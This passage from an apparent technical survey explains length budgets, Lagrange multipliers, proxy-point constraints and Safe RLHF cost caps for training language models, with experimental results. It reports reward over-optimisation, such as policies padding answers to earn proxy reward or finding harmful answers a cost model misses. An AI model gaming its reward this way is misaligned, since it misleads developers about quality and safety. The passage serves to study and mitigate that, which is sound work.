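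Accuracy fell more, especially on AIME, where it dropped by 19 points. The penalty was meant to spare hard questions by never applying to a group that contained a wrong answer, but this protected only the questions used in training. The model also shortened its reasoning on competition mathematics, where it needed the extra length.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model further, rewarding reasoning that helped to predict the model's own output. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the loss in the combined score and kept 80% of the token savings. It also raised AIME accuracy from 58.8% to 64.2%, still well below the level before compression. A simpler reward for every token of reasoning was competitive in this experiment, which suggests that compression lowered the score partly by removing text, and that longer reasoning restored that part.

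Shortening a model's reasoning can also affect properties other than accuracy and readability. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models shortened by various methods and found that they often became less safe, more prone to inventing facts or less reliable across languages. The damage varied by method. A version of DPO designed to protect these properties shortened reasoning by 19.3% and weakened them much less.

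*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with checkable rewards can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but that allowing longer responses during training may reduce this benefit even when performance improves.

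## Training to a token budget

With most of the penalties described so far, a developer chooses a weight and learns how long the model's answers are only after training. But developers often know in advance what length is acceptable, because it determines response time and computing cost. They can instead set a token budget, a limit on average response length, and have the weight adjusted automatically during training to meet it.

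### From a limit to a weight

With a budget of B tokens, the problem is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ L(y) ] ≤ B

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so hard problems can take more than B tokens if easy ones take fewer. The standard approach moves the limit into the objective, using a Lagrange multiplier λ that can't be negative:

𝓛(π, λ) = E[r] − λ( E[L]/B − 1 )

The bracket is the overrun as a fraction of the budget. For each policy, we find the λ that makes 𝓛 as low as possible, then we choose the policy with the highest resulting value. If a policy is over the budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers 𝓛 without limit. If a policy is within the budget, 𝓛 is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the average reward. We therefore choose the policy with the highest average reward among those within the budget.

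Training approximates this by alternating two updates. The first holds λ fixed and changes the policy to increase

E[ r − λ(L − B)/B ]

which amounts to ordinary training with a charge of λ/B per token. The second holds the policy fixed and moves λ a small step, of size η, in the direction that lowers 𝓛:

λ ← max( λ + η( E[L]/B − 1 ), 0 )

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation for reinforcement learning in general. The multiplier rises while the average answer length is over the budget B and falls while it is under. It can settle at a positive value only if the average equals B, or at zero if the policy stays within the budget without a length penalty.

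At the ideal optimum described earlier, the penalty per token equals the slope of the frontier. With a budget, the developer chooses the length and training determines this slope, which is the reverse of a sweep.

### Charging only for the excess

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *LACONIC* that this standard method can badly disrupt a language model early in training. The linear cost, (L − B)/B, penalises every token whenever λ is positive, even in answers already within the budget. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, its average answer length fell below 10 tokens and its accuracy during training dropped from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final test accuracy was almost the same as with their own method.

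Early in training, answers also became far shorter for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further on mathematics. The budget was 1,500 tokens, but the final model's test answers averaged 3,281. This may be because the multiplier kept falling while answers were far below the budget, which left little to stop them from growing again.

LACONIC replaces the linear cost with a clipped one:

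c = max( (L − B)/B, 0 )

Each answer earns r − λc, and GRPO updates the policy using these rewards. The multiplier then changes according to the average length L̄ of the answers in the batch:

λ ← λ + η( L̄/B − 1 ), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ

For example, suppose B is 2,000 and λ is 0.2. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 at 1,500 tokens and 0.9 at 3,000, while a wrong answer gets 0 and −0.1 at the same lengths. If the batch averages 3,000 tokens and η is 0.002, the update adds 0.002 × (3,000/2,000 − 1) = 0.001 to λ, raising it to 0.201. If the next batch averages 1,600 tokens, λ falls by 0.0004.

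The multiplier depends on the unclipped average, so short answers can offset long ones. As with other penalty weights under GRPO, the multiplier's exact size matters mainly in groups that mix correct and wrong answers.

The ceiling is

Λ = B / (L_max − B)

where L_max is the maximum answer length in training. Without a ceiling, λ could grow until a long correct answer scored below a short wrong one. An answer of the maximum length has a cost of (L_max − B)/B, so at the ceiling it loses exactly 1. If it is correct, it then ties with a wrong answer that is within the budget. Shorter correct answers still score higher than that wrong answer, as does every correct answer when λ is below the ceiling. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1 for a budget of 2,000 and 0.33 for a budget of 1,000.

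The ceiling can also prevent training from meeting the budget. If λ reaches the ceiling while answers are still too long, the penalty can't get stronger.

### Results on DeepScaleR-1.5B

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. They compared LACONIC with Arora and Zanette's fixed penalty, with ThinkPrune, which lowers a hard token limit in stages, and with L1-Max, which trains the model to stay under a limit stated in the prompt.

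| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Fixed penalty | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |

LACONIC cut tokens by 52% and lost less than one point of accuracy on average. Accuracy changed more on some benchmarks, falling from 38.8% to 34.8% on AIME 2024 and rising from 27.6% to 31.8% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions.

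The table also shows that GRPO with no length term cut tokens by 33%. The starting model averaged more than 8,000 tokens on AIME 2024, but all of these training runs cut answers off at about 4,000, which itself acts as a length penalty.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, isolated this effect by training the same model with a similar limit and a reward for correctness alone. On five mathematics tests, its answers shrank from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens. Accuracy rose slightly at the checkpoint they selected, but fluctuated and declined as training continued. They also took correct answers generated under an 8,000-token limit and cut them off at 4,000 tokens. About 29% then failed the check, mostly because they lacked only the final result or the last few steps.

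Plain GRPO is therefore the fairer baseline for LACONIC. LACONIC cut tokens by a further 29% compared with GRPO and was 1.9 points more accurate. Starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500 tokens, it used 40% fewer tokens than GRPO at about the same accuracy. On the larger Qwen3-8B, a budget of 1,000 tokens cut token use by 46% relative to GRPO but lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 52.2%.

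### Tighter budgets

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with smaller budgets, leaving the other settings unchanged.

| Budget | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 | 34.8%, 3,976 tokens | 85.6%, 1,556 tokens |
| 1,750 | 49.11% | 2,410 | 31.2%, 3,803 | 84.8%, 1,516 |
| 1,500 | 48.33% | 2,119 | 29.6%, 3,458 | 84.4%, 1,353 |
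| 1,000 | 47.05% | 1,643 | 28.1%, 2,665 | 83.8%, 1,049 |

Each smaller budget gave shorter answers and lower accuracy, so all four models are on the frontier among these runs. Most of the loss was on AIME, where accuracy fell by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 on MATH.

Test answers were longer than the budget in every case, by 23% on average with a budget of 2,000 tokens and by 64% with a budget of 1,000. The average stayed near the budget during training, but the budget covers only the training problems. The tests included harder problems and allowed up to 32,000 tokens. A developer with a firm limit on average length in deployment would need to test the trained model on typical requests and probably set the training budget below that limit.

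The step size for the multiplier needed little tuning. At a budget of 1,500 tokens, step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 gave average lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens and accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3%.

To test whether the changing multiplier mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the 1,000-token run with λ fixed at three different values.

| Multiplier | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
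|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

Linear interpolation between the last two fixed runs gives about 42% accuracy at 1,643 tokens, so the adaptive run did about five points better at the same length. Some of this gap may be chance, since the table has only one run per setting. The run with λ fixed at 0.001 was 1.6 points less accurate than plain GRPO at almost the same average length, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

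### How much accuracy the method can lose

The clipped cost makes training more stable, but it no longer matches the original limit. The limit allows long answers if short ones offset them, whereas the clipped cost penalises every answer over the budget. Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the reward lost to this mismatch.

Let π̂ be the policy that training settles on, λ̂ its multiplier and π* the best policy within the budget. R is a policy's average reward and C its average clipped cost. Since π̂ maximises R − λ̂C,

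R(π̂) − λ̂C(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − λ̂C(π*)

The cost C(π̂) can't be negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives

R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ λ̂ · C(π*)

For example, if λ̂ is 0.1 and the best policy's excess averages 20% of the budget, the loss is at most two percentage points of accuracy. Nobody knows the best policy's excess, however, so Liu and colleagues assume the worst case. A policy that averages B tokens has the largest excess if a share B/L_max of its answers are at the maximum length and the rest are empty. Its average cost is then (L_max − B)/L_max, and multiplying this by the ceiling on λ gives

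R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ B / L_max

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the bound is 0.5, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points. The bound is useful only when the budget is a small fraction of the maximum length.

The proof that training settles also needs strong assumptions: each policy update finds the exact best policy for the current λ, the ceiling is high enough to enforce the budget, and average length changes continuously as λ rises. The last assumption fails in the earlier example with four possible responses and no KL term, where the best length jumped from 400 to 300 tokens when the penalty passed a threshold. With a budget of 350, the multiplier would keep moving back and forth across that threshold. Averaging over many prompts would smooth out such jumps, because each prompt has its own threshold.

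### A multiplier that returned to zero

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same multiplier update, and its penalty is also zero up to the target length. It gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, subtracts the penalty, and raises any result below −1 to −1. Wrong answers are already at the minimum, so in effect the penalty applies only to correct ones. A very long correct answer can score as low as a wrong answer, but no lower.

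The training runs allowed answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, so a tight length limit can't explain the results, though it can partly explain LACONIC's. For each target, Li and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with one fixed at its starting value. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of competition problems.

| Model and target length | Before training | Fixed multiplier | Adaptive multiplier |
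|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

The adaptive version gave shorter and more accurate answers in the first two comparisons, and the results were nearly equal in the third. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed value for each target, so a better value might have closed the gap in the first two. As with LACONIC, test answers were longer than the target.

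In the run with a target of 4,000 tokens, the multiplier λ rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By the end, answers to the training problems averaged about 2,000 tokens, and they did not get longer again as the penalty weakened. Perhaps longer answers no longer earned more reward on those problems, or the run ended before the answers could lengthen. The final model therefore depends on earlier penalties as well as the final value of λ, and a developer who looked only at that value would wrongly conclude that the penalty had no effect.

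### Limits on each answer

An average can meet a budget even when many individual answers don't. If half the answers have 500 tokens and half have 3,500, the average meets a 2,000-token budget, but half of the users wait for an answer 75% over it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) instead limit how often a model exceeds its budget.

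They trained agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, and stated the total and remaining budget in the prompt. Depending on the experiment, the budget covered tokens, steps or calls to other software. Each budget b has its own multiplier, which depends on the share p_b of attempts that exceed it:

λ_b ← λ_b + η( p_b − δ )

Here δ is the share the developer allows. Each budget has its own multiplier, so the policy can't make up for frequent overruns on tight budgets by staying within generous ones. The penalty for exceeding the budget is proportional to λ_b but capped at 1, so a successful attempt over the budget never scores below a failed one within it. Like LACONIC's ceiling, this cap can leave overruns more frequent than the developer allows.

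The penalty is the same for a small overrun as for a large one. If every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, the penalty cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and the policy gets no signal to use fewer tokens. Lamb and colleagues therefore tested a second version that adds a penalty that depends on the size of the overrun.

They compared ten rewards in eight experiments, using models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. For each budget, they measured how often models trained with each reward completed the task within it, and how far that rate fell below the best reward's. The average shortfall was 7.5 percentage points for the adaptive penalty alone and 2.9 with the added penalty, the smallest of the ten. A much simpler rule, which gives no reward to any attempt over the budget, had a shortfall of 3.3 points. Most comparisons used a single training run per reward, so the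 gap between 2.9 and 3.3 is too small to favour the more complicated method.

### A floor on accuracy

A developer may know what accuracy is acceptable but not how many tokens it requires. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reverse the problem. Their method, PALU, looks for the smallest length limit L on each question at which the policy's accuracy R stays at or above a floor C:

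minimise L subject to R ≥ C

The Lagrangian is now

L + λ( C − R )

so λ rises when accuracy is below the floor, which gives accuracy more weight relative to brevity. Gao and colleagues considered gradual updates to λ impractical because they require careful tuning and long training. PALU replaces them with a simple rule based on how often the policy solved the question in the previous pass through the data. If the policy solved it at least 80% of the time, the limit on that question falls. Otherwise the limit returns to its maximum of 16,000 tokens.

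The size of each cut depends on how much the correct answers vary in length. In the main experiment, each cut equalled the difference in length between the longest correct answer and the median one. Suppose the limit is 6,000 tokens and seven of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000. The median is 3,500, so the limit falls by 2,500 to 3,500. If the policy then wrote the same answers again, only four would fit, and the limit would return to 16,000. The limit stays lower only if the policy learns to solve the question in fewer tokens.

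PALU's reward has no length term. The pressure to be brief comes from cutting off responses at a token limit, as in Liu and colleagues' runs with plain GRPO, but PALU varies the limit by question. Questions that the policy solves less than 80% of the time keep the full limit, so PALU puts little pressure on the problems most likely to need long reasoning.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PALU cut the average answer from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens over five tests and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2%. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from the training itself, which covered 12,000 mathematics problems 20 times. The main comparison has no run with the same training and a constant limit, so it doesn't show how much the changing limits contributed.

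Gao and colleagues also trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions. With the smallest model, two methods that aimed for 8,000 tokens shortened the mathematics and logic answers but not the science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens. PALU shortened all three because its limits depend on the policy's own answers. However, if the correct answers to a question are all about equally long, PALU's cuts to the limit shrink towards zero.

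## Stopping each reward where it ceases to help

A token budget limits length but not the other side effects of over-optimisation. Developers can instead limit the proxy reward itself, so that the policy stops raising it once further gains would lower quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried this with two rewards at once in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They use the term "proxy point" for the value of a proxy reward beyond which the gold score begins to fall.

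Stopping training early has a similar effect when there is only one reward. With several rewards, the policy may reach each proxy point at a different time, so the right time to stop for one reward can be too early or too late for another. Fixed reward weights have a related weakness, because the best weights depend on how long training lasts.

### The test case

The policy was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Its task was to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, which has about 35,000 lines for training. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches the words, synonyms and phrasing of the original line. The other was an intent score. A classifier labels the purpose of each reply, such as informing or asking a question, and the score is 1 if this matches the purpose of the original line and 0 otherwise.

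The gold score combined six other text metrics. Three measured overlap with the original line and three were meant to measure diversity, with each group counting for half. The team chose metrics that would fall when either reward went too high, rather than trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show what developers can do once they have found proxy points, but not how common those points are. One of the diversity metrics was the length of the longest reply, so a sixth of the gold score directly favoured length.

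### Separate and joint proxy points

To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues ran PPO five times on each reward separately, without a KL term, and continued each run after the gold score had peaked. For both rewards, the gold score rose with the reward and then fell.

A peak found this way depends on how the other reward changed during training. Suppose true quality is 10 − (a − 4)² − (b − 4)², where a and b are the two rewards, so quality is highest when both equal 4. If training on a alone leaves b at zero, quality peaks at a = 4, the correct value. But if the rewards are correlated and b rises half as fast as a, quality peaks at a = 4.8. Between 4 and 4.8, raising a lowers quality, but the accompanying rise in b towards 4 increases it by more. Training on b alone would give the same misleading peak if a rose half as fast as b. A developer who set both limits at 4.8 would get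 a quality of 8.72 instead of 10.

The team therefore looked for a joint proxy point, the pair of reward values at which the gold score is highest. They fitted a surface to the measurements from all ten runs to predict the gold score from both rewards, then found its highest point, which differed from the pair of separate peaks. They set the limits for later experiments at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which means 48% of replies match the original line's purpose.

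The joint point is only a prediction, since none of the individual runs had reached it. The surface was a polynomial of degree 10, which can have up to 66 coefficients for two rewards. Such a polynomial can fluctuate sharply where data are scarce, so the team hid the regions with few measurements, a fix they describe as purely heuristic.

### Four ways to use the proxy points

In the published version of the paper, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) compare ordinary PPO with four methods that use proxy points.

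| Method | What training maximises | Constraints on averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | KL at or below a target |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of each reward to its proxy point | None |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at or below its proxy point, KL at or below a target |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
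| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each reward equal to its proxy point |

PPO-SAT subtracts the squared distance between each reward and its proxy point, so it still needs fixed weights to balance the two distances. It can also favour worse replies if training applies the formula to single replies. With a proxy point of 0.48, a reply with the right intent scores 1 and gets a penalty of 0.27, which is larger than the 0.23 penalty for a reply with the wrong intent, which scores 0.

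μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the roles in ordinary RLHF, where the reward is the objective and the KL term holds the policy back. Once each reward has a target, higher rewards are no longer the aim, and training needs some other way to choose among the policies that meet the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues choose the one closest to the starting model. They follow Gao and colleagues in treating KL as a resource that a policy should spend sparingly. The targets are essential, because without them the best policy would be the starting model itself.

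Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts much as it does for a token budget. The team bounds the multipliers to keep training stable and combines the advantages as

A = (2 − w_1 − w_2) · A_KL + w_1 · A_1 + w_2 · A_2

Here A_1 and A_2 are the advantages for the two rewards, A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the starting model, and w_1 and w_2 are the multipliers, which range from 0 to 1 in μ-PPO and from −1 to 1 in ξ-PPO. Suppose intent is far below its target and has a weight of 0.9, while METEOR is slightly above its target. Under μ-PPO, METEOR's weight can fall to 0, which leaves a weight of 1.1 on A_KL. METEOR may still drift upwards if the changes that improve intent also raise it. Under ξ-PPO, METEOR's weight can become negative, for example −0.3, and training then pushes METEOR back down.

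### Results

Ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT needed fixed weights, so the team gave each method ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points, and kept its best setting. The best weights for ordinary PPO were 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR. Finding the proxy points may have taken more gold measurements, because fitting the surface used scores from throughout training, while choosing weights requires only one score per run.

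Over 128,000 training steps and five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. ξ-PPO kept both rewards close to their targets. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may be why μ-PPO finished slightly lower. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but did worse than the other two constrained methods, probably because its training was less stable. In one run, its multipliers and rewards oscillated throughout.

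The team then trained ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds and no new tuning, and ξ-PPO was more stable. Ordinary PPO's fixed weights suited the original training time, but they keep rewarding higher scores however high the scores already are. Under ξ-PPO, a reward that passes its target loses weight and can become a penalty.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. When the team lowered both by 10%, to about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent, the gold score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. The policy met the easier targets sooner and was then trained mainly to stay close to the starting model. Raising the targets by 10% also gave worse results. If both rewards stay below their targets, both of their weights in the combined advantage can rise to 1, which leaves a weight of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 on closeness, so training pushed the rewards past the point where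 they were useful. The joint proxy point worked better than the two separate ones, as the example with a and b suggests.

### Searching for the targets during training

Finding the targets took ten full runs before the final one, or about 1.4 million training steps in total. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find them within a single run of 256,000 steps. They used the Nelder–Mead method, a search procedure from 1965 that requires a function's values but not its slope.

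With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair, and the team measures the gold score once the policy reaches it. The search then replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. If the worst pair is 0.42 for intent and 0.14 for METEOR, and the others are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.18), the midpoint is (0.47, 0.19) and the new pair is (0.52, 0.24). The search may then move further in that direction, try a point closer to the midpoint or shrink the whole triangle around the best pair, depending on the new pair's gold score.

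The team started the search triangle near the starting model's own scores, because random targets were often impossible to reach together, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They allowed at most an eighth of the run for each pair, then measured the gold score even if the policy had not reached the targets. They also reused earlier measurements for pairs within 5% of one already reached.

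The method reached strong gold scores in less than a fifth of the total training steps. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, while at least one stopped at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable targets was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair. A search over more rewards would be harder.

Choosing targets by gold score makes that score less useful as an independent check. The chosen targets may score best partly through luck or because of a flaw in the gold metric. A fair final test would need another measure that was not used in the search. The same applies to ordinary PPO when developers use the gold score to choose its weights.

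### What GPT-2's replies looked like

The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and two rewards, and nobody rated the replies. The paper's samples suggest that a higher gold score did not guarantee good conversation. When a speaker had just been rejected by New York University, the original reply was "I am really sorry to hear that", while the ξ-PPO model replied, "What did you do?" When a patient had a sore throat and a headache, the ordinary PPO model replied, "You're always so busy", and the ξ-PPO model did better with a question about a fever.

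All of the methods also need some access to a gold score. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training now and then to get scores from human raters, and the 2024 version adds the option of using an AI model's feedback. Collecting these scores is easier to justify if the same targets work for many runs, but the targets may need to be measured again whenever the reward model, the prompts or the policy changes.

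### A re-test with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to a modern chatbot. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those comparisons. To find the proxy point, they ran PPO past the peak in gold reward several times and chose the most conservative of the resulting values.

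ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score went on changing. Dai, Chen and colleagues concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to mark where over-optimisation begins. Training was also unstable. The length of ξ-PPO's answers varied unpredictably, more than under any other method they tried, while ordinary PPO's answers grew towards the maximum length.

The gold score can change while the proxy reward stays constant because many policies earn the same average proxy reward. One might give short, accurate answers, while another might give weaker answers with enough padding to earn the same reward. In theory, the closeness objective selects one of these policies, so a gold score that keeps changing suggests that training had not converged.

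Even if training had settled, the method had less to offer here because there was only one reward. With multiplier ξ and target θ, training maximises

−KL + ξ( E[r] − θ )

Dividing by a positive ξ gives E[r] − KL/ξ − θ. The target θ is a constant, so this is the ordinary RLHF objective with a KL weight of β = 1/ξ. At the ideal optimum, ξ-PPO with one reward is therefore the same as a KL penalty tuned to reach a chosen reward. It can stop the policy at a better point on the usual path but can't improve the path itself, much as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty. The re-test did not cover balancing several rewards, the method's original purpose. It also replaced the smooth bound on the multiplier with a cut-off at −1 and 1, because the smooth version adjusted too slowly in a run with few updates.

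Dai, Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for over-optimisation, which may also explain why a limit on average reward is weak. They trained each proxy reward model to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data. A token with almost no predicted probability suggests that the answer is unlike the reward model's training data. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons between answers without such tokens, but on only 58–62% when the answers contained them. Answers with these tokens became more common as training continued.

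BSPO assigns a very low value to unfamiliar tokens and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising throughout training. This fits the idea that the content of the answers matters more than the level of the reward, but BSPO's developers ran the comparison themselves and used a model as the gold standard.

### A cap on harm

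Constraints can also limit something a developer wants less of, as a token budget does. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to limit harmful content in *Safe RLHF*. People's judgements of helpfulness and harm often conflict. A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime may be more helpful than a refusal, but it is also more harmful. The team therefore asked annotators to rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and to label each response as safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm.

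They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm data. If y_1 is the more harmful response in a pair and y_2 the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

−log σ( C(y_1) − C(y_2) ) − log σ( s_1 · C(y_1) ) − log σ( s_2 · C(y_2) )

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which teaches the model to rank responses by harm. The others push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. For example, a safe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is −2, but 2.13 if its cost is +2. Zero thus becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the labels provide a natural limit. Proxy points have no such anchor, which is why Moskovitz and colleagues had to run past the peak to find them.

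Ideally every response would have a cost below zero, but this is hard to guarantee during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues instead limited the average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. They set it at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two. The stricter limit leaves a margin but still allows some harmful responses. Safe responses can offset them in the average, just as short answers can offset long ones under a token budget.

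The three rounds started from the team's own version of Alpaca-7B and cut the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo score, a rating based on human raters' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the starting model. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new comparisons, and from the second round the team added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

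A more direct test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but, according to GPT-4, improved the model less than *Safe RLHF* did. The weights were widely spaced, with none between 2 and 5, so a finer sweep might have come closer to its results.

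*Safe RLHF* caps only the cost, so the policy can still over-optimise the helpfulness reward. The cost is also a learned proxy, so the policy could meet the limit by finding harmful answers that the cost model misses. In the last two rounds, the cost models correctly classified about 85% of test responses as safe or unsafe. The policy could also refuse too often, although the helpfulness reward discourages this.

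Later work has kept the basic design. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with a capped average cost as the standard form of constrained RLHF. Li, Ju and Shroff allow fixed weights on some objectives and multipliers on others. A developer still has to choose the cap. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) found, using data from *Safe RLHF*, that a looser cap raised helpfulness scores but lowered harmlessness scores.

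*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee a policy that is both within the limit and as helpful as the limit allows. It replaces the method's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. This penalty drops to zero as soon as the average is within the limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can stay positive for a while afterwards and keep pushing the cost down.

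## Sweeps and constraints compared

With a token budget, the developer fixes the length and training finds the weight, which is the reverse of a sweep. In theory, both methods lead to the same frontier.

Suppose training includes a KL term and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. As the weight α rises from zero, the best policy's average length falls smoothly towards that of the shortest possible answers. For every budget B in between, there is therefore a weight at which the average length is exactly B. The best policy at that weight is on the frontier, so it has the highest F, the reward minus the KL term, of any policy within the budget.

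In the earlier example with four responses and a KL term, α = 0.6 per 100 tokens gave an average of 264 tokens. A developer who set a budget of 264 tokens would get the same policy, with a multiplier of 0.6. With several limits, Li and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to meet every limit with some margin.

### A response that no weight selects

The match is less exact without the KL term. Suppose the 300-token response in the example has a proxy reward of 2.3 instead of 2.6, and nothing else changes.

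| Length (tokens) | Proxy reward | True quality | Proxy reward after a penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The 300-token response beats the 200-token one only when α is below 0.3 and beats the 400-token one only when α is above 0.7, so no weight selects it. A sweep therefore jumps from 400 tokens to 200 at α = 0.5 and misses the 300-token response, which has the highest true quality.

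With an average budget of 300 tokens, the policy doesn't settle on the 300-token response either, because it can get a higher proxy reward by giving the 200- and 400-token responses half the time each. This mix has an average proxy reward of 2.5, compared with 2.3 for the 300-token response, but its average true quality is 1.8, compared with 2.1. A limit of 300 tokens on every response would work here, because the 300-token response has the highest proxy reward of those allowed.

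The two methods differ at the jump. At α = 0.5, the 200-token response, the 400-token response and any mix of the two score the same, so a run could end with an average length anywhere between 200 and 400 tokens. Only the budget determines the mix. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that fixing the weights at the correct multipliers from the start doesn't guarantee the constrained solution, which may require a policy that chooses at random.

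Restoring the KL term removes the tie but doesn't make the best response common. With β = 0.2 and equal probabilities under the reference model, the policy at α = 0.5 averages 293 tokens and gives the 300-token response only 15% of the time. The average length is also sensitive to the weight α, falling to 248 tokens when α is raised to 0.6.

A neural network may not be able to produce every mix of responses, which can create a larger difference between the methods. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a single parameter x between 0 and π/2. The loss is cos x, the cost is sin x, and training should minimise the loss while keeping the cost within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best value is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. A fixed penalty weight c changes the objective to

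minimise cos x + c · sin x

The minimum is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, x goes to π/2, where the cost is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, x goes to 0, where the cost is zero but the loss is as high as possible. A Lagrangian method found the right value, but only with extra terms to steady the multiplier.

However, choosing between the two ends with equal probability would meet the limit on average with a loss of only 0.5. Language models already sample their responses, so they may be able to do something similar. In that case, a sweep misses only policies that a mix would match or beat on proxy reward. Such a policy can still be better for users, as the 300-token response shows.

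### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The multiplier keeps rising until the average length falls to the budget. By then the penalty may be too heavy, so answers keep getting shorter. The multiplier then falls, often too far, and answers grow past the budget again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares this update to a controller that responds only to accumulated error.

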